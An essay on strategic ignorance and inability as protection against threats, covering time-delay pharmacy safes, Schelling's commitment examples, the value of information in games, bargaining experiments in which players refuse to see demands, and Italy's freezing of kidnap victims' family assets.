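# Strategic ignorance as protection against threats, and why it is worth less to a much stronger party

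## How being unable to know or comply can defeat a threat

A threat is a demand backed by a harm the target will suffer for not complying. For it to work, the target must hear the demand, understand it and be able to meet it. When the target visibly can't do one of these things, the threat is pointless, and the threatener may not make it. So people sometimes do better by knowing less, or being able to do less, than they could. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to know something because others will act differently once they see that you don't know it. Strategic inability means arranging, for the same reason, to be unable to open, pay, prove or unlock something. Both ideas draw heavily on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, and they appear in ransom policy, elections and encryption. It is less clear how well they work when the target is much stronger than anyone who might threaten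 it, as a very capable AI might one day be.

Suppose a robber shows a pharmacy clerk a knife and demands the opioids. Normally the clerk can hand them over, and does. But if the opioids are in a time-delay safe, it stays locked for another five or ten minutes after the clerk enters the code. However frightened the clerk is, more threats won't open it sooner. The robber can wait while the police may be on their way, or leave without the drugs. A robber who had known about the delay beforehand would probably have gone somewhere else.

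The safe is a commitment device, an arrangement by which someone removes or penalises some of their own later options so that others expect them not to use those options. The pharmacy gave up quick access to its own stock before anyone asked for it.

Inability protects against a threat when four conditions hold. It must be real, because if the manager has an override code, the robber will ask for the manager. It must be visible before the robber makes the threat, which is why pharmacies put signs about their safes on the door. It must leave no substitute demand, since a robber who can't get the opioids may settle for the cash in the till. Finally, the threatener must gain only from compliance, as in extortion, where he wants only the thing he demands. The robber gains nothing from hurting the clerk, but a former employee with a grudge might enjoy it, so a safe would not deter him.

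### What happened when shops fitted the safes

On 15 September 2015, the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, which regulates the profession there, began requiring pharmacies to keep narcotics in a locked metal safe with a time delay of at least five minutes, run security cameras, and post signs announcing the safe and the cameras. In *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019) used monthly police counts up to April 2017 to test whether pharmacy robberies departed from their earlier trend when the rule began. Their regression allows for both a one-off drop and a change in the trend, and controls for season, the length of the month and the long-term general fall in crime.

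In Vancouver, the estimated one-off drop in robberies was 83% in the model with every control and 94% in a reduced model that kept only the statistically significant variables. The suburbs around Vancouver and the province's Interior saw no sudden drop, but robberies there fell by roughly 20% a month afterwards. The suburban result appears only in the reduced model, and the Interior result misses the usual 5% significance threshold. On Vancouver Island the rule made no detectable difference, possibly because there were so few robberies to begin with.

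The 83% drop can't all be credited to the delay, because safes, cameras and signs were introduced at the same time. The study had no proper control group, although robberies in Vancouver as a whole had been falling for years while pharmacy robberies rose, so the pharmacies weren't just following the citywide trend. Andresen and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation, and they couldn't check whether thieves switched from robbery to burglary. The College also funded the study of its own rule, but had no part in the design or analysis.

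An older case with a longer record comes from Victoria, Australia, where the state betting agency ran about 430 outlets, most of them shops that held a lot of cash. The agency gave selling staff a time-lock cash box in late 1980, capped the cash at each selling position at A$500 in late 1981, and put time locks on the main safes in late 1987. Notices at the entrances advertised these measures. *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) compares the agency's yearly robbery counts with those for banks and other commercial premises. The betting shops were robbed 87 times in 1979 and 1980, and another 87 times over the next six years. Bank robberies in the state rose from 44 in 1980 to 104 in 1983, and were still at 81 in 1986.

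The 1987 figures fit this pattern less well. Betting-shop robberies jumped to 28, and the average haul rose above its 1979 level (without adjusting for inflation). Bank robberies also jumped that year, so perhaps it was just a bad year. Robbers may instead have worked out that staff could still open the main safe, though Clarke and McGrath don't raise this possibility. Demanding that staff open it would be just the kind of substitute demand that defeats this protection. After the main safes got their locks, robberies fell to 14 in 1988, and the only one in the first half of 1989 netted A$5.

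Clarke and McGrath also estimated how much money the cash boxes saved. If robberies of betting shops had followed the trend at other premises, and each had taken the 1979–80 average, the losses from 1981 to 1986 would have been A$771,209. The actual losses were A$157,064. After subtracting the A$360,000 spent on the boxes, the saving was just over A$250,000. They acknowledge that this estimate is crude. The cap on cash also makes it harder to interpret, because a smaller prize puts robbers off whether or not the clerk can reach the rest.

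*Target hardening of banks in Australia* (Clarke et al., 1991) reviews mixed American results on cash reduction. Once transit companies combined flat fares with safes on the buses, robberies of drivers almost stopped in New York and 18 other cities. But a 1988 study by Hunter found that Florida convenience stores with signs about a drop safe or time-release safe were robbed as often as stores without such signs. Robbers may not have read or believed the signs, or they may have been content with whatever was in the till. Clarke et al. also reported that nobody had yet published an evaluation of cash-reduction policies in banks.

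Some robbers go elsewhere. Indiana had 651 pharmacy robberies between 2009 and 2016, according to Fox News' *Indiana crackdown on opioids sparks more pharmacy robberies*, and the large chains responded with time-delay safes. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* reports 70% fewer robberies at CVS pharmacies in Indianapolis since 2015, but this is the company's own figure and has no comparison group. Campus Safety's *Indiana Pharmacy Robberies Increase Amid Stronger Restrictions on Opioid Prescriptions* describes criminals turning to small suburban pharmacies that might not have such safes. In Australia, the Australian Institute of Criminology noted that pharmacies' share of robberies had fallen while service stations' share had risen. But Clarke looked for signs that robbers had shifted between banks and other premises in Victoria over the ten years to 1988 and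 found none.

A time-delayed safe that sends a robber next door has worked for the pharmacy that installed it, but for the police or a regulator the problem has only moved. That is one reason to require the safes in every pharmacy, as Ontario has done. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *How do time-delayed safes make pharmacies safer?* says the aim is to stop thieves from coming in at all. Toronto police credit the requirement with a steep fall in pharmacy robberies, according to CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto*.

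### When inability is worth having

Not every pharmacist is happy. Jakleen Abdelmalak, who owns a pharmacy in Mississauga, near Toronto, went through two robberies within three days in April 2022. In insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone* she argues that some robbers are already very anxious when they come in, that a wait of five or ten minutes won't deter all of them, and that the delay could then leave staff in more danger than before. She is describing a real cost, and a simple formula shows how it trades off against the benefit. Over some period, say a year, inability is worth

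qD − mH − L

where

- q is the chance that somebody threatens a target who is able to comply,
- D is what the demand would cost that target,
- m is the chance that a threatener who has not noticed the inability does the harm anyway,
- H is the size of that harm, and
- L is the cost of doing without access, such as customers waiting for the safe to open.

The first term is what a target saves by not attracting threats. The other two are what it pays.

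In a made-up example, q = 5%, D = 2,000, m = 0.5%, H = 10,000 and L = 30. The saving is 100, the expected harm is 50 and the inconvenience is 30, so inability is better by 20. If m rises to 1%, the expected harm doubles to 100 and inability is worse by 30. The break-even value of m is 0.7%. An increase of half a percentage point in the chance of an oblivious robber turning violent is enough to reverse the result because the harm in this example is five times as large as the demand. The sign on the door, which tells robbers about the inability, therefore deserves nearly as much attention as the safe.

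The formula assumes that a robber who can't get the drugs takes nothing. If he empties the till instead, the formula overstates the value of inability, because the saving is only the difference between the two hauls. It also assumes that a clerk who complies goes unhurt. Compliance is sometimes dangerous too, in which case a drop in robberies is worth more than qD. All of these quantities can change with the relative strength of the two sides.

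### Schelling's examples

Schelling (1960) made this argument well before criminologists did. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he was mostly interested in nuclear deterrence, but he kept returning to small domestic cases, several involving his children, because the logic is easier to see there. His general claim is that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". Someone facing a threat does not always gain from good communications, complete information, or full command of their own actions and assets.

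Schelling wrote that you could evade extortion by drugging your own brain, isolating yourself somewhere remote, having a court impound your assets, or breaking the hand you use to sign cheques. Each of these disables something that people usually count as part of being a rational agent. Schelling thought such capacities were much less personal than they sound, since they include the reliability of the mail, the legal system, the good sense of your employees, and your hearing aid, which can switch off when somebody raises an unwelcome subject. His other examples are an old English law against paying tribute to coastal pirates, and the secret ballot, which leaves a voter with no way to prove how he voted.

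A threat can also fail because its target never receives the message. A parent's "stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" has no effect on a child who is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspects that children know this. Criminals can't frighten a witness into telling a particular false story if he is in custody and nobody can tell him what the story is. Drivers at a busy junction avoid looking at the policeman directing traffic. He has to ticket a driver who sees his signal and ignores it, because that driver is defying the law, but he has more important things to do than ticket one who was merely stupid and didn't look.

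Schelling also imagines two people bargaining by letter, each able to make a final offer that becomes binding when he signs it. If both sign incompatible offers, there is no deal and both lose. A bargainer who is known to be unreachable by post has an advantage, because news of the other's final offer can't arrive in time to stop him from making his own. The other bargainer knows this and has to hold back.

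A small abstract game from the book shows the mechanism. Column chooses first, then Row. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays ii | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Row is free to respond as he likes, he will answer I with i and II with ii. Column expects this and plays I, which gives Column 5 instead of 2. Row gets 2. Now suppose that before the game starts, Row publicly attaches a penalty of 5 to his own choice of i. He will then play ii whatever Column does, so Column would get 1 from I and 2 from II, and plays II. Row gets 5 and never incurs the penalty. Schelling treats commitments, threats and promises alike as moves in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of his own payoffs.

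He also describes how this can fail. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. The seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If someone else can lift an inability, it protects only to the extent that this person is hard to reach, which is presumably why CVS stresses that staff cannot override the delay on its safes.

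Schelling's tariff example bears on substitute demands. Two countries are negotiating over cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's delegates aren't authorized even to discuss other goods, the first country has to postpone the threat, because its demand can't reach anyone who could act on it. If all the goods are on one agenda, the threat works again.

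His most important warning concerns a threatener who doesn't realise that the target can't hear or comply. Such a person may make the threat, get nothing, and then feel bound to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. (This is the m in the formula.) So soldiers facing a riot have to look deaf to the crowd's threats as well as be deaf to them, by catching nobody's eye, showing no reaction to jeers, and behaving as if they couldn't tell one rioter from another.

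Schelling argues all of this from examples, and some of them are thin. For instance, he says his remark that patients in mental hospitals cultivate an indifference to punishment is second-hand. His influence on theory is not in doubt, though. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the game theorist Roger Myerson reviews that influence and quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, as crediting Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether someone can make firm commitments.

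### Why information can hurt in a game but not alone

Refusing free information seems even stranger than giving up a capacity on purpose, because there is a well-known argument that refusing can never help. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do with it than without it. For someone deciding alone, against nothing but chance, this value is never negative, because she can ignore what she has learned and do what she would have done anyway. The statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that adding noise to what such a person observes can't raise her expected payoff. These results assume an ideal decision-maker, who reasons correctly, gets information for free and isn't upset by bad news.

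For example, if someone draws a card from a shuffled deck and pays you 50 for correctly guessing whether it is red or black, you win 25 on average. If you can look at the card first, you always win 50, so looking is worth 25.

With a second player, this can reverse. Auster and Dana use a game of guessing whether a card is red or black, in which each player's expected payoff falls from 25 to about 1 if one of them peeks at the card. The following rules, for example, produce that result. The first player names a colour aloud, then the second does. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 50 and the other gets nothing. If they name the same colour, each gets 1.

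When neither player has seen the card, the second player should always contradict the first. That gives each of them an even chance of 50, or 25 on average, compared with 1 for agreeing. If the first player peeks while the second watches, naming the true colour can't hurt the first player, and it wins 50 if the second player contradicts it. The second player knows this, so she copies whatever she hears, and they each get 1. The peek reduces each player's expected gain from 25 to 1, so the first player would be better off without it.

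The first player could ignore the card, as the lone guesser could, but it wouldn't help, because the second player saw him look and has no reason to believe that he is now guessing at random. Looking would help the second player if she peeked instead, because she would use what she saw only after the first player had committed to a guess. She would wait for his blind guess and then name the true colour. Half the time they would agree and get 1 each, and half the time she would win 50, so she expects 25.5 while he expects 0.5.

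The same thing happens in less artificial settings. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, discuss two firms that make the same product. They earn equal profits if they choose their output at the same time, but if one chooses first and the other sees its choice, the follower knows more and earns less. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Choosing simultaneously, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. When the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower would like to announce that it will ignore what it sees and make 4 units regardless. But once the leader has made 6, making 4 would lower the follower's profit, and the leader knows that.

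Bertschinger and colleagues also prove, much more generally, that practically every game can have a negative marginal value of information. A player's source of information can be adjusted in many ways, such as by changing how often it errs in each kind of case. Any small adjustment changes both how much information she gets and the payoff she expects. The marginal value of information is the change in payoff divided by the change in information. Unless payoff and information rise fastest in exactly the same direction, which would be a coincidence, some small adjustment will lower the information and raise the payoff, making this ratio negative.

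The theorem shows that information can have negative value beyond a few clever examples, but it doesn't establish whether someone facing a particular threat should avoid information. It assumes that there are no prior limits on how the source may change, and a real person usually can't adjust it so finely. The same geometry also guarantees, outside special cases, adjustments where more information goes with a higher payoff. And part of the result has nothing to do with other players. When information is measured by a single number, even a lone decision-maker can gain from "less" of it, by trading a lot of irrelevant detail for a little that matters. Blackwell's comparison rules out such trades because it only ever adds noise to the same signal.

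Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that examples like the card game compare two different games, one where everybody knows that the player is ignorant and one where everybody knows that he isn't. If both situations are part of one larger game, and only that player's information improves while everyone else's knowledge stays the same, including what they know about him, he can't end up worse off. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, describes this guarantee as covering information that the other players don't know he has.

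The card game illustrates this. If the first player peeks in secret, he names the true colour, the second player contradicts him as usual, and the first player collects 50 instead of 25. He sees the same card when he peeks in public, but he loses 24 because the second player knows he has looked.

A target can sometimes protect herself by learning everything and pretending not to know, but the threatener has to believe her, and a target who gains from seeming ignorant will claim to be ignorant whether or not she is. The alternative is to actually remain ignorant, which economists have started to model. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2021) studies people who can publicly commit not to look at information meant for them. Schelling had already given a practical reason to do more than pretend when he discussed how the house buyer could convince the seller that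 $16,000 was his limit. A true claim is generally easier to prove than a false one, so the buyer does best to make his claim true.

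## Laboratory bargainers who refuse to see the other side's demand

To gain from staying ignorant, people have to notice the advantage and then turn down free, obviously relevant information, and it isn't clear that ordinary people would. Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested this most directly in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, where bargainers could refuse to see a demand before the other side had made it.

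### The game and the prediction

Two players have 100 points to divide. The first demands a whole number of points, and then the second does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they demanded. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

Suppose the second player cares only about points and sees the first player's demand before making her own. Her best reply is to demand exactly what is left. If he has demanded 99, for example, she can demand 1 and get it, or demand more and get nothing. He can work this out beforehand, so he demands 99 or even 100, which leaves her with one point at most.

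Suppose she has irrevocably chosen not to see his demand, and he knows this. She can't adjust to what he demands, so demanding 99 only works if she happens to ask for 1 or less, and he has no reason to expect that. The situation is equivalent to both players making their demands at the same time. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100, such as 80 and 20 or 50 and 50, are stable, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own. Poulsen and Roos assume that players will settle on 50 each because an equal split is the obvious one. They need that assumption to predict how much she gains, but refusing to look leaves her no worse off than looking as long as it gets her at least one point.

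If he can't observe whether she looks, refusing to look doesn't help her. He will make the same demand either way, and seeing it lets her claim exactly the remainder. So she should look, he should expect her to, and she again gets one point.

### What the players did

The experiment took place at the University of Copenhagen in 2006 with 254 participants. They played 15 rounds, always in the same role but with a random partner each time. After every round, both players learned what the other had demanded and whether the second player had looked. A hundred points were worth about $3.60.

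Poulsen and Roos ran four versions of the experiment. In the public version, the second player decided in advance whether to see the first player's demand, and he learned her decision before he made his demand. The hidden version was the same, except that he didn't learn her decision. In the late version, she decided after he had made his demand, and again he didn't learn her decision. In the fourth version, she had no choice and always saw the demand. Second players in that version earned an average of 34.6 points a round.

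| Version | Second players who refused to look | Their average points if they refused | Average points if they looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Hidden | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Late | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |

The 70.7% is an average over all 15 rounds. In the public version, fewer than 40% of second players refused at first. The share then rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round and was above 85% by the end.

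Publicly refusing to see the other side's demand had almost exactly the predicted effect on what players demanded. In the 382 bargains where the second player refused, the first player demanded exactly 50 in 343 and the second player demanded exactly 50 in 337. When the second player chose to look, the first player demanded 63 on average and the second player demanded 43.

Second players who looked at the demand got about 31 points, rather than the one point the theory predicts, because they punished greedy demands. In the version where the second player always saw the demand, about 22% of those facing a demand for 65 asked for more than the remaining 35, which left both players with nothing. When the demand was 80, 70% did so. First players seem to have expected something like this and kept their demands down. So even a second player who could see the demand had some protection, because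 she might refuse a bad deal out of spite or a sense of fairness. Refusing to look added about 15 points, compared with the 49 that the theory implies.

Surprisingly, her 15-point gain hardly affected the first player's earnings. He earned 46.1 on average when she refused to look and 45.9 when she looked. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier write-up of the same experiment, reports that the two sides agreed in 93% of the blind bargains and 76% of the others. Dividing earnings by these rates gives each side's average per agreement. When she refused to look, hers rose from about 41 to 50 and his fell from about 60 to 50. He earned about the same overall because they agreed more often.

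### Being ignorant and being seen to be ignorant

The public and hidden versions differ only in whether the first player knows if the second player has chosen to look at his demand. If ignorance helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping people calm, it should have helped in both versions. But refusing to look was associated with 15 more points for the second player when the first player knew about it and 12 fewer when he didn't. In the hidden version, first players demanded about 60 on average and second players who hadn't looked asked for about 49, which adds up to 109, so many of these bargains failed.

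Players chose for themselves whether to look at the demand, so comparing those who looked with those who refused can mislead. The refusers may have been better bargainers anyway, and in the public version more of their bargains came in later rounds, when everyone had had some practice. Comparing whole versions avoids most of this problem, because players didn't choose which version they were in. Second players, counting lookers and refusers together, averaged about 42 points in the public version, 31 in the hidden one and 35 where they always saw the demand. Being able to refuse visibly therefore gained them roughly 7 to 10 points a round, even though they looked nearly a third of the time.

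The late version tests whether committing first is enough, even if nobody sees it. In some earlier experiments, the order of moves changed people's behaviour even when nobody could observe the moves. Here the order made little difference. Second players refused somewhat more often in the hidden version than in the late one, but the gap was mostly in the early rounds and then closed. This fits the condition that an inability has to be visible before the threat.

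### Why it took them so long

In the hidden and late versions, where the right choice was to look, most second players did so from the first round. In the public version, they took many rounds to learn not to look. Poulsen thinks they brought an "information is good" bias into the laboratory. Information does help in most everyday decisions, so people have to unlearn the habit of seeking it in unusual cases. Individual players' records partly support this, since the more a player had earned from not looking in earlier rounds, the more likely she was to refuse again.

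Some players may have looked at the demand in early rounds because they worried that refusing would offend the first player, even though they saw its advantage. He demanded more than 50 in only 5 of the 382 bargains where the other player refused, so the worry was mistaken, but nobody could have known that in the first round.

Some people may also dislike not knowing. In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, Jamison and Karlan (2008) ran an experiment with 124 people at Berkeley that included a simple auction. Two bidders each learned what a piece of art was worth to them, and the higher bidder earned that amount minus their bid. In one version, both bidders also knew each other's values. This makes competition fiercer, because a bidder who knows how high the other can go has less room to bid low, and bidders in that version earned less. Yet when asked beforehand which version they preferred,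 about half chose the one with more information, and they were willing to pay for it. People who had avoided gambles with unknown odds earlier in the experiment were more likely to choose it. If discomfort with uncertainty is the cause, explaining the strategic benefit of knowing less might not change their minds.

The difficulty of the game probably matters too. Poulsen and Roos discuss an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which two competing firms could choose their output early or wait. Choosing early was always at least as good as waiting, but a substantial share of players waited, and that share fell only very slowly. These players also had to work out how output affects profit, which is harder than dividing 100 points.

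In the early rounds, most second players looked at the other side's demand. I expect those rounds to be a better guide than the late ones to how people respond to threats, because most victims of extortion don't get 15 attempts with feedback after each.

### How this differs from extortion

The public version of the Copenhagen game guaranteed all four of the conditions under which inability protects. The computer withheld the demand and told the first player so, and the first player had nothing else to demand and nothing to gain from a failed bargain. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people behave once the conditions hold, but not of how often they hold elsewhere. Poulsen says he deliberately left out how someone would create such a commitment, for example through a contract with a third party, and whether they could later renegotiate it.

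The players also faced no threat of harm in the usual sense. At worst, both went unpaid for a round and lost a few dollars at most. An extortionist typically threatens something that would hurt the target far more than it would hurt him. In the earlier formula, H was tiny, so these players risked very little by ignoring a demand.

Neither player was much stronger than the other. The first had the advantage of moving first, but either could ruin the deal for both, and neither could take the points by force or find another partner. Extortion experiments with unequal players use different games. The other bargaining experiments in this section are also played for small sums and without threats of harm, so they don't fill these gaps either.

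### When the other side might resent it

In Copenhagen, refusing to look usually led to an equal split, so the first player had little reason to resent it. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied ignorance that is easier to resent. Its 592 participants in Cologne each played once, as proposer or responder. The proposer offered one of two options, and if the responder rejected the offer, both got nothing. Option A paid the proposer €6 and option B paid €4. A coin toss determined the responder's payments. Half the time, A paid the responder €1 and B paid €5, so the two sides' interests conflicted. The other half, A paid the responder €5 and B paid €1, so A was better for both.

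The responder always knew how the toss had come out. In the first two versions, the experimenters decided whether the proposer knew too. In a third, the proposer could find out for free or choose not to, and the responder learned which. In a fourth, attempts to find out failed half the time, so a responder facing an ignorant proposer couldn't tell whether the proposer had tried. The next table gives the share of responders willing to accept the unfair offer, which was option A when it paid them only €1.

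| | Proposer knew | Proposer didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters decided | 11 of 16 (69%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Proposer decided | 14 of 35 (40%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Proposer decided, but looking could fail | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |

Responders were more forgiving of ignorant proposers in every row, but the evidence is weakest for deliberate, public ignorance. With so few people, a gap like the one between 58% and 40% would turn up about a third of the time even if responders didn't care whether the proposer had looked. Conrads and Irlenbusch also asked the 35 responders whose proposers had looked what they would have done if the proposer had stayed ignorant. Of these, 14 had accepted the unfair offer, and 21 said they would have accepted it from an ignorant proposer. That makes a real effect more likely, though the question was hypothetical.

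The difference was larger when looking could fail, but still not significant at the 5% level. Ignorant proposers in that version did earn significantly more, averaging €5.20 compared with €4.83 for those who had looked successfully. The published article, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013), makes the narrower claim that ignorance is beneficial when opponents are uncertain about one's intentions.

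Informed proposers often gave up money voluntarily. When they discovered that interests conflicted, 17 of 20 offered the fair option, B, and took €4. A better comparison is therefore with a proposer who cares only about money. Given the acceptance rates in the version with public, deliberate ignorance, a proposer who refused to look and always offered A would average €4.75, while one who looked and offered B when interests conflicted would average €5.00. In the version where looking could fail, staying ignorant would average about €4.94 and looking successfully about €4.86. Ignorance did better than knowingly making an unfair offer, but not clearly better than finding out and being fair.

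Some proposers clearly had the responder's reaction in mind. About a quarter stayed ignorant when the responder would learn of it, but only 4 of 32 did so in a fifth version, where the responder would not find out. One proposer wrote afterwards that not looking provided an excuse for offering A.

Ignorance gave the proposer in Cologne an excuse, so the responder blamed the proposer less. Unlike a locked safe, it did not remove any choices. The proposer could still offer either option, and the responder could still reject it. Having an excuse may help in a negotiation, where people care about how the other side has treated them. It should matter much less to an extortionist who only wants the money.

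### Ignorance that weakens a bargainer

Ignorance can also make a bargainer easier to exploit. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* cites a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers when they knew that their opponents were unaware of how much money there was to divide.

Some people choose this kind of ignorance. *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* describes an experiment in which a responder might receive an offer of 10 cents without knowing whether the proposer had started with 20 cents or a dollar. Finding out was free, but 53% of responders chose not to. They rejected 6% of the unfair offers, while those who found out rejected 39%. The researchers think that the ignorant responders were protecting themselves from feeling angry about an unfair offer.

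The proposer in this experiment had already made the offer, so he couldn't take advantage of the responder's ignorance. If he had known about it beforehand, he could have kept more for himself with little risk. Only the possibility of rejection restrains a proposer, and a responder who won't check whether an offer is unfair mostly gives up that threat. Not looking stopped responders here from objecting to a large demand, whereas in the Copenhagen game it stopped the second player from giving in to one.

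### Games of common and conflicting interest

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested whether people adjust to this kind of difference. They showed each pair of participants two games and let each person choose, for free, whether to learn which one they would play. Before play began, each person was told what the other had chosen. In one setting both games were of common interest, in another both were of conflicting interest, and in a third there was one of each. Someone who simply likes or dislikes information would choose the same way in all three settings, while someone thinking strategically would base the choice on the games.

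Kandel and colleagues found that people's willingness to forgo information was in line with what rational players would do. Participants also recognised that forgoing it could lead the other person to cooperate more. These results suggest that people understand strategic ignorance better than the slow learning in Copenhagen would suggest.

A made-up example shows how ignorance can reassure someone that you won't exploit them, which is different from protecting yourself against a threat. Suppose you can trust me or walk away, and walking away gives us 1 each. If you trust me and I cooperate, we get 3 each. I can also try to cheat you by choosing left or right. One choice gives me 5 and the other gives me 0, and which one depends on the game we are in. You get nothing either way. If I know the game, I will cheat and take the 5, so you walk away. If you can see that I don't know it, you can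 tell that cheating is worth only 2.5 to me on average, less than the 3 from cooperating, so you trust me and we both get 3.

Mutual ignorance doesn't always keep people cooperating, though. Bruttel, an economist at the University of Potsdam, studied pairs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Cooperation usually collapses towards the end, when players have little future cooperation left to protect. Pairs who didn't know when the game would end avoided that collapse, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game. The decline was especially fast when players didn't know that their partner had also wanted not to know.

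## Kidnappers, ransoms and money that cannot be paid

The laboratory bargainers who refused to look at a demand had only a few dollars at stake. In 1991, Italy began making families unable to pay a ransom while kidnappers were still holding their relatives. This resembles Schelling's idea of having a court impound your assets, except that the state imposed it on families, most of whom didn't want it, and only after the kidnapping.

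### The Italian asset freeze

Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012, 511 of them from 1974 to 1984. They have details of 654, about two-thirds of which appear to be the work of the ’Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Its gangs often seized people in the north and hid them in the Aspromonte mountains, more than a thousand kilometres away. Of the 654 hostages, the kidnappers released 440, police or others freed 94, 41 escaped and 79 died.

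Before 1991, each magistrate decided whether to freeze a family's money. In January 1988, for example, kidnappers took Cesare Casella in Pavia and demanded eight billion lire. They came down to one billion, which his family paid that August, and then told the family to consider it a first instalment. Vincenzo Calia, the magistrate who took over the investigation, froze the relatives' bank accounts. The kidnappers kept demanding money, at one stage another five billion lire, and attempts to make a second payment failed. On Christmas Eve 1989, Calia sent an armoured copy of the ransom car to the meeting place, with one armed officer driving and another in the boot, and they captured one of the gang. Casella freed himself five weeks later, after 743 days in captivity.

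His case supports both sides of the argument about freezing assets. Paying had not freed him and had encouraged the kidnappers to ask for more. But the freeze didn't persuade the gang to give up, and he spent well over a year in captivity after that payment.

The law of 15 March 1991 made the freeze compulsory and automatic for the assets of the victim and close family. It also restricted kidnap insurance, allowed the Interior Ministry to set up joint investigation units, and was meant to end the state's secret payments to intermediaries. The authorities didn't start applying the compulsory freeze until the end of the year, according to *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012).

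Some families got round the freeze by not reporting the kidnapping, so no magistrate knew to freeze anything. Others had a friend or business acquaintance quietly collect the money. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms continued after 1991, and say there was more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before. Some of that money may have come from secret state funds. If so, the state sometimes paid the kidnappers after stopping the family from paying, though nobody can document how often.

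### Shorter captivity, or longer?

It isn't obvious whether a freeze should shorten or lengthen a kidnapping. Detotto and colleagues model a kidnapper who decides each day whether to take the family's current offer or wait for a better one. The offer rises with time, because the family gets more desperate and can sell things. But every extra day is another chance for the hostage to escape or die, or for the police to arrive. In a simplified version that leaves out punishment, the kidnapper keeps waiting as long as

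s(R + z) − c > R

where

- R is today's offer,
- z is how much the offer rises in a day,
- s is the chance that nothing goes wrong before tomorrow, and
- c is the cost of guarding the hostage for another day.

The kidnapper therefore settles once the offer, R, reaches (sz − c)/(1 − s). If s is 99%, the offer rises by €10,000 a day (z) and guarding costs €1,000 a day (c), he will hold out for €890,000. If the family starts at €500,000, that takes 39 days.

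If a freeze halves the daily rise in the offer to €5,000, the kidnapper's threshold drops to €395,000. The family is already offering more than that, so he settles immediately. But if the freeze instead cuts the first offer to €100,000 while friends still raise another €10,000 a day, he waits 79 days. So a freeze shortens captivity if it mainly stops the offer from growing, and lengthens it if it mainly takes away cash the family could have paid at the start.

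Detotto and colleagues expected the compulsory freeze on families' assets to shorten kidnappings, because a family that moves fast can pay before the authorities act. They tested this on 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. In their main estimate, a kidnapping under the freeze was 11% more likely to end on any given day than one before it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, kidnappings had been getting longer for decades. When the model includes that trend, kidnappings under the freeze are about three times as likely to end on a given day, a statistically significant difference.

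The second estimate assumes that kidnappings would have kept getting longer without the freeze, and only about 17 of the 134 cases came after it. Some of these lasted about 200 days, while the rest were "express" kidnappings that ended within a few days, for instance after the kidnappers had forced the victim to empty an account at a cash machine. This is what one would expect if the freeze encouraged some kidnappers to hurry and left others waiting for friends of the family to find the money.

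Detotto and colleagues also report that the law made express kidnappings significantly more common, but the effect they estimate has 47 zeros after the decimal point. This looks more like a statistical model failing on a handful of cases than a finding about kidnappers. In the abstract of the published version, *Understanding Ransom Kidnappings and Their Duration* (2014), they report only that deterrence policies had mixed effects on how long kidnappings lasted.

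More worryingly, the 134 cases leave out the 28 Sardinian hostages who died. If a freeze led some kidnappers to kill hostages they couldn't ransom, this analysis would miss those deaths. The book chapter *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) says that limits on a family's ability to pay make kidnapping less frequent but may affect deaths and the length of captivity. Across Italy, Barbieri and Mete see no marked change in the share of hostages who died, apart from a brief spike in 1989, before the law.

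Other laws probably affected that share too. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that more hostages died after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, since murder then added less to a kidnapper's sentence. The death rate came back down after Italy also raised the penalty for murder.

### Why the kidnappings stopped

Most of the fall in Italian kidnappings came before the 1991 law, although supporters of ransom bans often cite Italy as a success because kidnapping had largely faded away a few years after it. Lesmes and Liska (2024), in *What is Old is New Again*, take yearly counts from Barbieri and Mete's data. Kidnappings peaked at 73 in 1977 and were below 10 in 1990. There were 12 in 1991. The number dipped in 1992, rose in 1993, and tapered off after 1994.

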